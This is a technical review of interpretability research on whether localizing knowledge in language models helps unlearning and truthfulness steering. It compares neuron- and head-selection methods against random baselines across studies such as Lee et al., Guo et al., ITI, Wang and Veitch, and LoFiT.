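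The clearest evidence in favour of localization comes from Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They studied passages that a model can recite almost word for word, and they looked for the responsible neurons inside MLP blocks. A block's output is a weighted sum,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, a fixed set of weights. Switching a neuron off sets $m_i$ to zero, which removes $v_i$ from the sum.

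One study tested whether localization methods find the right neurons by planting information in known places. It used 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, a fresh copy of the model was trained by updating only the value vectors of a random 1% or 0.1% of its neurons. The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still recites the sentence. When the planting had used 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the 0.5% that Hard Concrete ranked highest included 82.3% of the planted ones. A random choice of the same size would include 0.5% of them on average.

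They then tested 505 passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorized during its original training. Given 32 tokens of a passage, the model reproduces the next 48 almost perfectly. They switched off 0.5% of the neurons in each layer except the lowest and measured how many percentage points the model's token accuracy fell.

| Neurons chosen by | Loss on the target passage | Loss on other memorized passages |
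|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (a softer version of the same idea) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients (the knowledge-neuron score) | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations (how strongly a neuron contributes) | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Location matters here, since the random-site control did almost nothing. But the neurons were not specific to one passage. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among lines from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. They also found that switching off neurons in a single layer usually erased much less than switching off the same number across all layers, so a passage may not be stored in any one layer.

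Success in this study means only that the model no longer recites the passage. The researchers did not test rewordings or retraining. They switched neurons off rather than training them because such a crude operation is very unlikely to succeed at the wrong site. Training is much more flexible, and they warned that it might work even without good localization.

### Training a chosen part of the model

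Most unlearning methods use training, and there localized sites no longer have an advantage over random ones. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three localization methods on LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The models had to forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of all value vectors, and the researchers trained only those vectors, using negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid. As a control, they trained a random 10%.

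Any unlearning method can remove more knowledge by damaging the model more, so comparing methods at one arbitrary stopping point is unfair. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5%. At each step they measured extraction strength, which is high if the model needs only a small part of an answer to complete the rest. They plotted retention against forgetting, and a larger area under the curve means a better trade-off. They also compared the methods' forget quality at the point where general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its starting value.

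| Value vectors chosen by | Area, LLaMA | Forget quality, LLaMA | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | .529 | −14.87 | .582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | .522 | −16.84 | .542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | .491 | −15.97 | .508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | .525 | −16.61 | .517 | −15.17 |

(Higher is better in every column. MemFlex and WAGLE select by gradients.)

Random vectors did best on all four measures. The researchers had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to select value vectors instead of their original units, which might have made them less effective. But WAGLE still did no better than random selection when the researchers reran it in its original form, on individual weights.

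To test whether the three methods had simply picked the wrong sites, Lee and colleagues stored the knowledge in a known location. They trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then ran unlearning twice, once on those vectors and once on a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds, knowing the true location brought no significant benefit (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO on LLaMA, the area was .619 for the true location and .625 for the wrong one. With five seeds, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but it would have detected a large one.

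Training on final outputs might have been too indirect to benefit from the right location, so they also trained each MLP block to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones.

This is strong evidence against the narrow claim that removing a fact requires changing the particular neurons that hold it. It is weaker evidence about layers, because a random 10% of the whole model's neurons includes some from every layer, including whichever layers matter. Extraction strength also measures only the model's output. It is a stricter test than a plain prompt because it gives the model part of the answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer would return after retraining.

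### Tracing outputs and finding where the model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization can help remove knowledge if it targets the components that look up a fact. They use a two-stage account of recall much like the one in the ROME paper. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, early MLP blocks add the sport to the athlete's representation (fact lookup), and later components turn it into an answer (extraction). Causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, score a component by its effect on the final answer, an approach the paper calls output tracing. Output tracing may favour extraction components because they act most directly on the output. Damaging them suppresses the answer in one prompt format, but the sport stays in the residual stream, where a different prompt can still retrieve it.

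They trained probes to read the sport of 1,567 athletes at each layer, and took the lookup stage to be the MLP blocks where probe accuracy climbs steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The climb shows where the model adds the information, whereas the layer with the highest accuracy may only be one where the information is still present.

The probes don't work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For this dataset, the researchers first found the components that act directly on the output, then the MLP blocks that influence the output through those components.

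In one test, models were made to forget every basketball player by training only the selected components. The lookup, tracing and random selections each had the same number of parameters.

| Components trained | Still correct, original prompt | Still correct, multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | .002 | .110 | .613 |
| Causal tracing | .201 | .849 | .611 |
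| Attribution patching | .000 | .767 | .602 |
| Random | .952 | .822 | .612 |
| All MLP blocks | .000 | .279 | .606 |
| Whole model | .000 | .196 | .595 |

The apparent success of unlearning guided by attribution patching depends on the test. The model seems to forget the facts completely when given the original prompt, but it still answers three quarters of the questions correctly in multiple choice. The forgetting carries over to multiple choice far better when training targets the sites where the model looks up facts.

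The lookup method's lead over training with no localization is much smaller than its lead over causal tracing. Training the whole model leaves 19.6% of the multiple-choice answers correct and lowers general knowledge by about two points, while training only the lookup sites leaves 11.0% correct. The random-site control is hardly usable as a comparison, because it failed to remove the facts even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues had trained it with settings tuned for causal tracing, although they found that the best learning rate depends heavily on which components are trained.

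They report larger gains for replacing knowledge. When they gave selected athletes a wrong sport, only the edits at the lookup sites carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Models edited there picked the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any other model did. Edits at the lookup sites also did best on multiple-choice questions for CounterFact.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

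Relearning tests are meant to distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that the model has stopped expressing. Guo and colleagues retrained the models in which they had changed athletes' sports, using the true sports of half those athletes, and tested them on the other half. If the edits had erased the original links, retraining on one half shouldn't help the models recover the other. The models recovered up to 63% of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup sites.

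This large difference between two localization methods doesn't show that localizing works better than not localizing. In the appendix, the researchers describe the whole-model, all-MLP and random baselines as "competitive" with fact lookup on this test. The test also showed no clear difference between the methods on CounterFact, where no model relearned more than 7%. The edits had assigned the athletes a new sport, so the test concerned facts that were replaced rather than removed. The researchers couldn't run a valid version for a whole sport, because a model that relearns half the basketball players can guess the rest.

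As further evidence, they report that probes could still recover the true sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits guided by output tracing. This is partly unavoidable, because training a later layer can't change what earlier layers compute, and causal tracing had mostly selected later MLP blocks in Gemma-7B.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) combined retraining with a known location for the knowledge. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other personal data. They assigned the data for each group of people to its own random 5% of the individual weights, so the forget set and the retain set occupied different weights. After unlearning, they measured how well the changes to the weights identified those that held the forget set, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance and 1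 meaning perfect separation.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO that can change any weight, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method for which the researchers specified the weights to change scored 0.915. SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle, so location again made little difference to the model's output.

A difference appeared when the models were retrained on other people's data and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, and SimNPO leaked somewhat more. Models unlearned with MemFlex or AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT that edits early-to-middle layers, leaked a large share. However, the oracle and SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licences equally well.

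Boglioni and colleagues take the email result as a sign that precise targeting leads to real erasure. But their comparison can't isolate the effect of location, because the oracle also used a different loss function from SimNPO and trained far fewer weights. It needs a control that applies the oracle's loss to a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues included that kind of control but didn't retrain their models afterwards. An experiment with both the control and the retraining would be more informative than either result alone.

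The outcome of a relearning test also depends on how the model is retrained. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, for three unlearning methods, retraining on text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten material restored more of it than retraining on text about the same topic. Retraining with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, restored it faster than full retraining. Guo and colleagues used LoRA and facts of exactly the same form, while Boglioni and colleagues used new question-and-answer pairs about other people. Their recovery rates therefore aren't comparable, and a low rate under one kind of retraining doesn't guarantee a low rate under another.

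Some separate evidence supports the idea that relearning depends on location. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes from tests on three benchmarks that robustness depends on which weights an unlearning method changes, not only on how far it moves them. Its score favours changes to weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. However, the score mostly distinguishes methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them, and it is much less informative about differences among methods that change nearly all weights.

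### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how success was measured explain part of the disagreement. In the editing experiments of Guo and colleagues, all localization methods did about equally well on the original prompts and differed only in other formats. Lee and colleagues got their null result using measures close to the original prompt, where one would expect little difference. The localization method explains another part, since lookup sites and traced sites gave very different results on the same multiple-choice test.

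Chang and colleagues found a large advantage over random sites and Lee and colleagues found none, although both measured output and both tested the Activations method. Chang and colleagues switched neurons off. Switching off the neurons chosen by Activations lowered Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on the target passage by 26.8 points, compared with 0.2 for random neurons. Lee and colleagues trained the chosen neurons instead, and the method did worse than a random choice in both models. The studies also differ in models and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching neurons off rather than training them. Still, the most likely explanation, which Chang and colleagues had anticipated, is that switching off a neuron can remove only what that neuron contributes, while training can build a counteracting signal almost anywhere.

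In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a fact is best removed from the place that stores it. They planted 36 facts through known sets of parameters, then compared two places to unlearn each one. A localization score identified where the facts were stored with near-perfect accuracy (0.981, where 0.5 is chance), but the place that stored a fact was the better place to remove it for only 17 of the 36. LoRA was better for 35, so always using it would have worked almost perfectly without any localization. However, the study compared two ways of changing a model rather than two layers.

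The best weights to train also depend on the training objective. When Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of weights for NPO and for SimNPO, the two sets had only about a quarter of their members in common. They therefore rank each group of weights $g$ by what the planned update would do there:

$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

Each $e$ is a first-order gradient estimate of the effect of changing only that group. The term $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, while $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to retained and specially protected behaviour. The term $e_N$ is the predicted effect on neutral text, and it lowers the score of groups that disturb everything. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Like Datta and colleagues' gradient method for editing, the score depends on the intended change.

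The method beat ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons on a version of TOFU when combined with an optional revision of the selection late in training, although several margins were close to zero. On the LACUNA models, it beat the chosen rivals in all six comparisons that used the NPO or SimNPO loss. Several fixed selections did better than it with gradient difference, the loss that the LACUNA oracle uses. All these comparisons rank methods by forgetting minus collateral damage at the end of unlearning, so they don't show whether a better-chosen set of weights also makes the knowledge harder to relearn.

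## Attention heads chosen by probe accuracy for truthfulness

Like researchers who want to remove knowledge from a model, those who want to steer it must choose which activations to change. In inference-time intervention (ITI), Li and colleagues trained a probe on every attention head and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. Two years later, Wang and Veitch replaced ITI's steering vectors with optimized ones and found that randomly chosen heads often worked as well as those chosen by probe accuracy.

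### How inference-time intervention works

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer with a popular misconception. In LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers. They took this gap to mean that the model holds information about truth that its answers don't reflect, and designed ITI to make the model use that information when it answers.

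1. They pair each question with its listed true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs. They run each pair through the model and record every head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers.
2. They train a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and test it on the rest. The best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3%. Probes on many other heads did no better than guessing.
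3. They keep the $K$ heads with the highest accuracy. For each one, they compute the difference-of-means direction $\theta$, from false answers to true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along it.
4. While the model writes an answer, they push each chosen head's output $\alpha$ standard deviations along $\theta$, and repeat this for every new token.

With the MLP block left out, a steered layer computes

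$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_h\,(z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream before the layer, $z_h$ is the unsteered output of head $h$, and the matrix $Q_h$ maps the shifted output into the stream. For heads outside the top $K$, $\theta$ is zero.

No theory determines $K$ and $\alpha$, so Li and colleagues tried a range of values on a tenth of the questions and chose $K = 48$ heads and a strength of $\alpha = 15$. A larger $\alpha$ makes more answers true, but the model also replies "I have no comment" more often, which counts as true. Their main score therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, as judged by two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.

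On this score, ITI raised Alpaca-7B from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls this score truthfulness, but the share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The multiple-choice score, which measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the listed false ones, rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. This difference between free answers and multiple choice recurs in the later studies.

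### What the original comparisons tested

Li and colleagues compared their choice of heads in LLaMA-7B with two alternatives. The first steers every head. The second trains one probe on the outputs of all heads together, which reaches 84.4% accuracy, and steers the individual numbers with the largest weights in that probe. It steers as many numbers as the chosen heads contain. Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each method.

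| What they steered | Strength | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every head | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 28.3% | 0.08 |
| Individual numbers | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 28.7% | 1.95 |
| Heads with the best probes | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

(Drift is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions on web text before and after steering. Without steering, the first score is 30.5%.)

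Steering the chosen heads gave the best main score. Steering individual numbers produced more true answers but fewer informative ones, and disturbed the model's other predictions about seven times as much. The three methods scored almost the same on multiple choice.

The chosen heads' lead of 3.1 points over individual numbers is also less secure than it looks. An appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs for the heads' main score. The column is labelled as a percentage, but one question out of 817 is worth 0.12 percentage points, so the figure is almost certainly a proportion. That would make the standard deviation about 5 points, which is larger than the lead.

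None of these comparisons steers an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Steering all 1,024 heads includes those the probes selected, so the lower score shows that adding ITI's vectors at the other heads does harm. It doesn't show that the probes picked better heads than a random draw would have.

Li and colleagues compared steering directions and found that the difference of means clearly beat the probe's own vector. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, scored 33.4%, slightly below the probe's vector. They explain the advantage of the difference of means geometrically. When two clouds of points are elongated, the boundary that best separates them need not be perpendicular to the line between their centres. They suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. The same caution applies to choosing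 heads by probe accuracy.

### Whether a more accurate probe chooses better heads

If probe accuracy identifies the right heads, a better probe should lead to better steering. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, tested this in LLaMA-2-7B by replacing the linear probe with a small network with one hidden layer and averaging activations over several tokens at the end of the answer instead of using only the last one. Averaging four tokens for the probe and six for the steering vector worked best.

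| Probe | Tokens used | Multiple choice (MC1) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 33.5% | 0 |
| Linear (ITI) | last | 36.4% | 0.40 |
| Hidden layer | last | 40.8% | 1.40 |
| Linear | several | 43.0% | 0.25 |
| Hidden layer | several | 50.2% | 0.43 |

(MC1 is the share of questions for which the model gives the true answer the highest probability.)

The probe affects only the choice of heads, because the steering vectors are averages that don't depend on it. With the number of tokens held fixed, the better probe added 4.4 points in one comparison and 7.2 in the other. The 4.4-point gain is hard to interpret because drift more than tripled. Hoscilowicz and colleagues also report that using more tokens helped especially in the probing step. This supports the idea that better probes find better heads for the kind of vector ITI uses.

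The evidence from Hoscilowicz and colleagues is limited because they report only multiple-choice scores, chose the numbers of tokens by trying combinations on TruthfulQA itself, and did not test random heads for comparison. Using their improved probe, they also found information about truth spread much more widely than the linear probe had shown, with the largest gains in accuracy in the first six layers. This undermines the idea that only a few heads specialise in truthfulness.

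More accurate probes don't always improve steering. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that steers a model while it works through mathematics and coding problems. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing linear probes with more expressive ones raised probe accuracy from about 78% to 84%. But the steered model solved 82.2% of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 82.9% with the linear probes, and the differences on the other four tests were just as small. The paper attributes this to a separate optimization step that computes the steering vectors after probing. If so, the quality of the vectors can matter more than the quality of the localization, as Wang and Veitch had found more directly.

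### Random heads with ITI's own vectors

Wang and Veitch first ran the missing control, a comparison with randomly chosen heads. They repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B with the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate, fewer than the 48 that Li and colleagues had settled on. They also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way and compared the model's free-form answers.

Steering the chosen heads improved truthfulness more than steering random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have concluded without further testing that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

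Wang and Veitch suggested that random heads might instead fail because their vectors are poor, rather than because they are the wrong places to steer. ITI uses the same activations to choose a head and to compute its vector. If true and false answers produce nearly the same activations at a head, the probe does badly there, and the difference between the two average activations is mostly noise.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a head's 128 numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a researcher averages 1,500 true and 1,500 false answers, about what half of TruthfulQA supplies. The error in the difference of means then has a typical length of

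$$\sqrt{128 \cdot \frac{2}{1500}} \approx 0.41$$

Under these assumptions, a probe accuracy of 83% corresponds to a distance of about 1.9 between the true means, and the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the correct one. At an accuracy of 55%, the distance is 0.25 and the similarity falls to about 0.52. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the estimated direction should still be less reliable for heads with low probe accuracy. ITI compounds this problem by pushing every head by the same number of standard deviations, however unreliable the direction.

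### Optimizing the edit

A fair comparison between sites needs the best edit available at each one. Wang and Veitch approximated it with a method from preference tuning, the kind of training that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They rearranged TruthfulQA into pairs, each with a question $x_i$, a true answer $y_i^+$ and a false answer $y_i^-$, and trained on 6,560 of them with an objective called IPO:

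$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \left[\log\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} \Big/ \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi_\phi$ those of the edited model. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the balance from the false answer to the true one. The loss is zero when this shift equals $1/(2\tau)$, so training does not favor a larger shift, which could damage the model's other abilities. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, which must be a slip, since maximizing a squared distance would drive the model away from the target.) The tested values of $\tau$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1, the target is 5, so the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's has to grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. At 0.5, the factor is only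 about 2.7.

The next step confines the edit to particular heads. In each layer, a matrix $W$ turns the outputs of all 32 heads, joined into one vector $o$ of 4,096 numbers, into the layer's contribution to the residual stream. Wang and Veitch trained a LoRA add-on to $W$ in its smallest form, rank 1, where the added matrix is the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a$:

$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,o = Wo + \langle a, o\rangle\, b$$

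The right-hand side has the form of steering. The edit adds the vector $b$ to the stream, with a strength $\langle a, o\rangle$ that the model recomputes for each token. However, $b$ belongs to the residual stream, where the heads' contributions are already summed, so no part of it corresponds to a single head. They therefore replaced $b$ with $Wb$, which splits by head:

$$\langle a, o\rangle\, Wb = \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_h\, b_h$$

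Each $b_h$ now serves as ITI's steering vector for head $h$. Setting $b_h$ to zero for the heads that were not chosen limits the edit to the chosen ones.

When the optimized edit could change every head, it gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. Wang and Veitch describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, although it changes only the attention output matrices and only by rank 1. Li and colleagues had gotten fewer truthful and informative answers when they steered every head with ITI. Given the optimized edit's success, that loss must have come from ITI's vectors rather than from steering more heads.

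The optimized edit at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes worked about as well as the unrestricted one. Wang and Veitch then optimized edits at the same random sets of heads where ITI's vectors had failed, and these often worked just as well. The advantage of the probe-selected heads, which had looked overwhelming with ITI's vectors, largely disappeared with optimized ones.

### One head at a time

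Editing sixteen heads may give an optimizer so much freedom that their location hardly matters. Wang and Veitch therefore optimized a separate edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these edits matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

This largely explains why the random sets succeeded. If 5 in 24 heads are good enough on their own, a random set of 16 has a 98% chance of including at least one, which the optimizer can use. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 24 heads, but even at the low end of its 95% confidence interval, where 7% of heads suffice, the chance is about 69%. Comparing chosen sets of 16 heads with random ones therefore provides little evidence about location, whichever ranking is used to choose them.

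Location matters when only one head is edited. Edits at 19 of the 24 single heads fell short, so a researcher who picked a head at random would fail about four times in five. It is unclear whether choosing heads by probe accuracy would improve those odds. The five successful heads had low probe accuracy, which shows that heads with poor probes can work but is only weak evidence that probe accuracy doesn't help predict success. If "high" accuracy means being among the 48 most accurate of the 1,024 heads, five heads drawn at random would include a high-accuracy one only about 21% of the time, even if accuracy were unrelated to success. Testing whether high-accuracy heads succeed more often would require optimizing an edit at each of them in turn and comparing their success rate with 5 in 24.

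The optimized edit can also use information from outside the chosen head, because Wang and Veitch restricted $b$ to that head but left $a$ free. The strength of the edit can therefore depend on the output of all 32 heads in the layer. Editing a head with a poor probe might succeed because the edit detects truthfulness in another head's output and uses the chosen head only to write to the residual stream. Wang and Veitch left $a$ free to come closer to the best possible edit, and note that they could have used a constant strength instead. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of where an edit can influence the model than of where the model holds information about truthfulness.

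After optimization, intervening on the heads with the most accurate probes still gave slightly higher multiple-choice scores than intervening on random heads. Wang and Veitch point out that multiple choice measures the probabilities of fixed answers, and a model can give the true answer a higher probability than the false one while being unlikely to write either. The probes were trained on the same kind of fixed answers. The chosen heads may therefore be special for changing what the model "knows", in a loose sense, but not what it writes, though Wang and Veitch caution that the evidence for this is not rigorous.

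They draw two conclusions. First, a successful edit at a site is not, by itself, evidence that the behaviour is located there, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for factual edits. One clear counterexample is enough to establish this. Second, if an edit at an unrelated head can make a model truthful or untruthful, nobody can rely on watching a small set of "truthfulness heads" to detect the change. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one dataset, so it can't show how often edits mislead in this way.

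### Trained vectors in three other models

An experiment published before Wang and Veitch's helps fill this gap. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) also trained the steering vectors and compared chosen heads with random ones, in Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 models. Their vectors are constant offsets, so the edit can't use information from neighbouring heads. They steered 3% of the heads in each model (16, 32 and 48 heads) and trained the offsets on TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers with direct preference optimization, a close relative of IPO.

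| Model | No steering | ITI | Trained, random heads | Trained, heads with best probes | Gain kept by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 63% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 92% |

(The scores are MC1 percentages. The last column divides the gain over no steering at random heads by the gain at the heads with the best probes.)

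Training the vectors mattered far more than choosing the heads. Trained vectors at random heads beat ITI's vectors at the best-probed heads by 13 to 26 points. In two of the three models, random heads also kept more than 90% of the gain. In Llama 2-7B, however, the best-probed heads beat random heads by 10.5 points, a large difference that counts against generalizing from the Alpaca result.

All of these are multiple-choice scores, on which Wang and Veitch's chosen heads also kept a lead. Yin and colleagues tested free answers too, but only with their finished method, so they didn't compare the different sets of heads on that measure. The two studies are therefore compatible. For multiple-choice scores, there is some reason to prefer the heads with the best probes, even when training the vectors. The only evidence comparing heads on free answers comes from Alpaca, and it shows no such advantage.

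Yin and colleagues ran the same comparison on two reasoning tasks, with probes trained to tell correct from incorrect responses. On MQuAKE, which asks a model to reason from a made-up change to a fact, the heads with the best probes scored 1.9 to 7.5 points higher than random heads in all three models. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations, they scored 1.2 to 3.1 points lower in all three. For probes, the CLUTRR results contradict the paper's claim that selection is consistently better than random sampling. Averaged over models and tasks, the heads with the best probes scored 71.9 and random heads 69.4.

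Some choices were much worse than random. When Yin and colleagues used probes to choose whole layers instead of single heads, Llama 2-13B scored 31.5 on TruthfulQA, barely above the unsteered model and 23 points below the score with random heads. Using heads selected for a different task lowered the TruthfulQA score by up to 10 points and in some cases also did worse than using random ones. A random set is unlikely to do that badly because it is spread across all the model's layers and will usually include some usable heads, whereas a set concentrated in one or two layers may include none.

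### What probe accuracy selects for

The results so far are consistent with two explanations of ITI's success. Probes may find the heads where the model represents truthfulness, in which case steering works because it acts on that representation. Or they may find the heads where a difference of means gives a reliable steering vector, and steering works because the vector is good.

The chosen heads could do better with ITI's vectors either because truthfulness sits in those few heads or because ITI's vectors are worse at the other heads. Training a good vector at every head distinguishes these explanations, since the gap between the chosen heads and the others should close only if the second is right. With trained vectors, the gap closed in Alpaca for free answers and nearly closed in Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B for multiple choice. Most of this evidence fits the second explanation, but Llama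 2-7B is an unexplained exception.

Under the second reading, ranking heads by probe accuracy is still useful to ITI users who have a few hundred labelled answers and don't want to train anything. They need heads where a simple average gives a useful vector, whether or not truthfulness "resides" there. Those willing to train the vectors gain much less from the ranking and might do better to put the effort into training.

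However, a reliable vector may still be ineffective, because a researcher can precisely measure the difference between true and false answers at a head whose output has little influence on what the model writes. Tests on newer models suggest that this happens in practice.

### Newer models and other rankings

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, ran ITI on newer models and proposed another way to rank heads. For each head, they train a network that compresses the activation into a short sequence of codes and then reconstructs the activation from them. An extra term in the training loss pulls together the codes of answers with the same label. Two small models then learn which code sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. For a new answer with codes $\kappa$, the score is

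$$r = \log p_{+}(\kappa) - \log p_{-}(\kappa)$$

and a head's rank depends on how often a true answer gets a higher score than a false one. Like probe accuracy, this measures how well one can read truthfulness from a head, but it can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses.

They steered the top 48 heads with ITI's difference-of-means vectors, so the table compares two choices of heads using the same kind of vector.

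| Model | No steering | Heads with best linear probes (ITI) | Heads chosen by REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

(The scores are MC1 percentages on TruthfulQA.)

In the three newer models, steering the heads with the best linear probes, as ITI does, gave worse results than no steering. Free-form answers showed the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model acting as judge rated 76.1% of the unsteered answers as truthful, 57.5% with ITI and 80.6% with the heads chosen by REAL. Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails because these models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. But their own method, REAL, steers the same models successfully with the same kind of vector, so usable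 heads exist and the linear probes did not identify them. Alternatively, their version of ITI may be faulty, which other teams could check by repeating the test.

This is a problem for the second reading as well as the first. Linear probes should be good at finding heads with a reliable difference of means, but in these models finding such heads was not enough.

The choice of heads mattered much less with trained vectors. Zhan and colleagues also combined their ranking with the vectors of Yin and colleagues, who had used training to choose their own heads. In three older Llama models, replacing those heads with REAL's added only 1.3 to 1.5 points. With ITI's vectors, switching from the heads with the most accurate probes to REAL's had added 4.2 to 6.9 points in the same models. The starting points differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the experiments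 on Alpaca and Gemma. Zhan and colleagues did not include random heads in these comparisons, and no test of optimized edits on the newer models has yet shown whether random heads would do as well.

The number of heads steered also affects the score. With ITI's ranking in Llama 2-7B-Chat, MC1 was 28.5 without steering, 27.3 with one head steered, 31.4 with ten, 25.2 with a hundred and 17.8 with all 1,024. Steering a hundred heads or more was worse than not steering, as one would expect if the vectors lower in the ranking are increasingly noisy.

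Yin and colleagues instead use training to choose the heads. They multiply each head's output by trainable scaling factors, train these on the task, and keep the heads whose factors changed most. They then discard the factors and train offsets for those heads alone. Averaged over the three models and three tasks, this scored 73.4, compared with 71.9 for the heads with the best probes and 69.4 for random ones. Training offsets for all heads and keeping those with the largest offsets averaged only 69.9. In Llama 2-13B, that method scored 40.1 on TruthfulQA, well below the 54.3 of random heads, so the heads with the largest trained offsets are not always the best places to intervene.

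Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object that scaling factors are a strange way to choose sites for offsets. Their method learns both at once. It gives each head a scaling vector $m$ and an offset $a$, each with its own gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$z' = (1 + g_m\, m) \odot z + g_a\, a$$

Here $z$ is the head's output and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. During training, a penalty on open gates pushes most gates to exactly zero, which leaves their heads unchanged. The same optimization therefore determines both which heads to edit and how to edit them.

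With 200 training examples per task, the joint method of Lai and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 53.7% to 70.6% on commonsense reasoning, while the two-step method of Yin and colleagues reached 56.2%. On a harder knowledge test, the joint method reached 47.0%, but the two-step method fell to 27.8%, below the unedited model's 40.0%. Lai and colleagues changed both the heads and the edit, so the gain can't be credited to better localization. None of the tasks tested truthfulness. Still, the two-step method's poor results suggest that a way of selecting heads that works on some models and tasks may fail on others.

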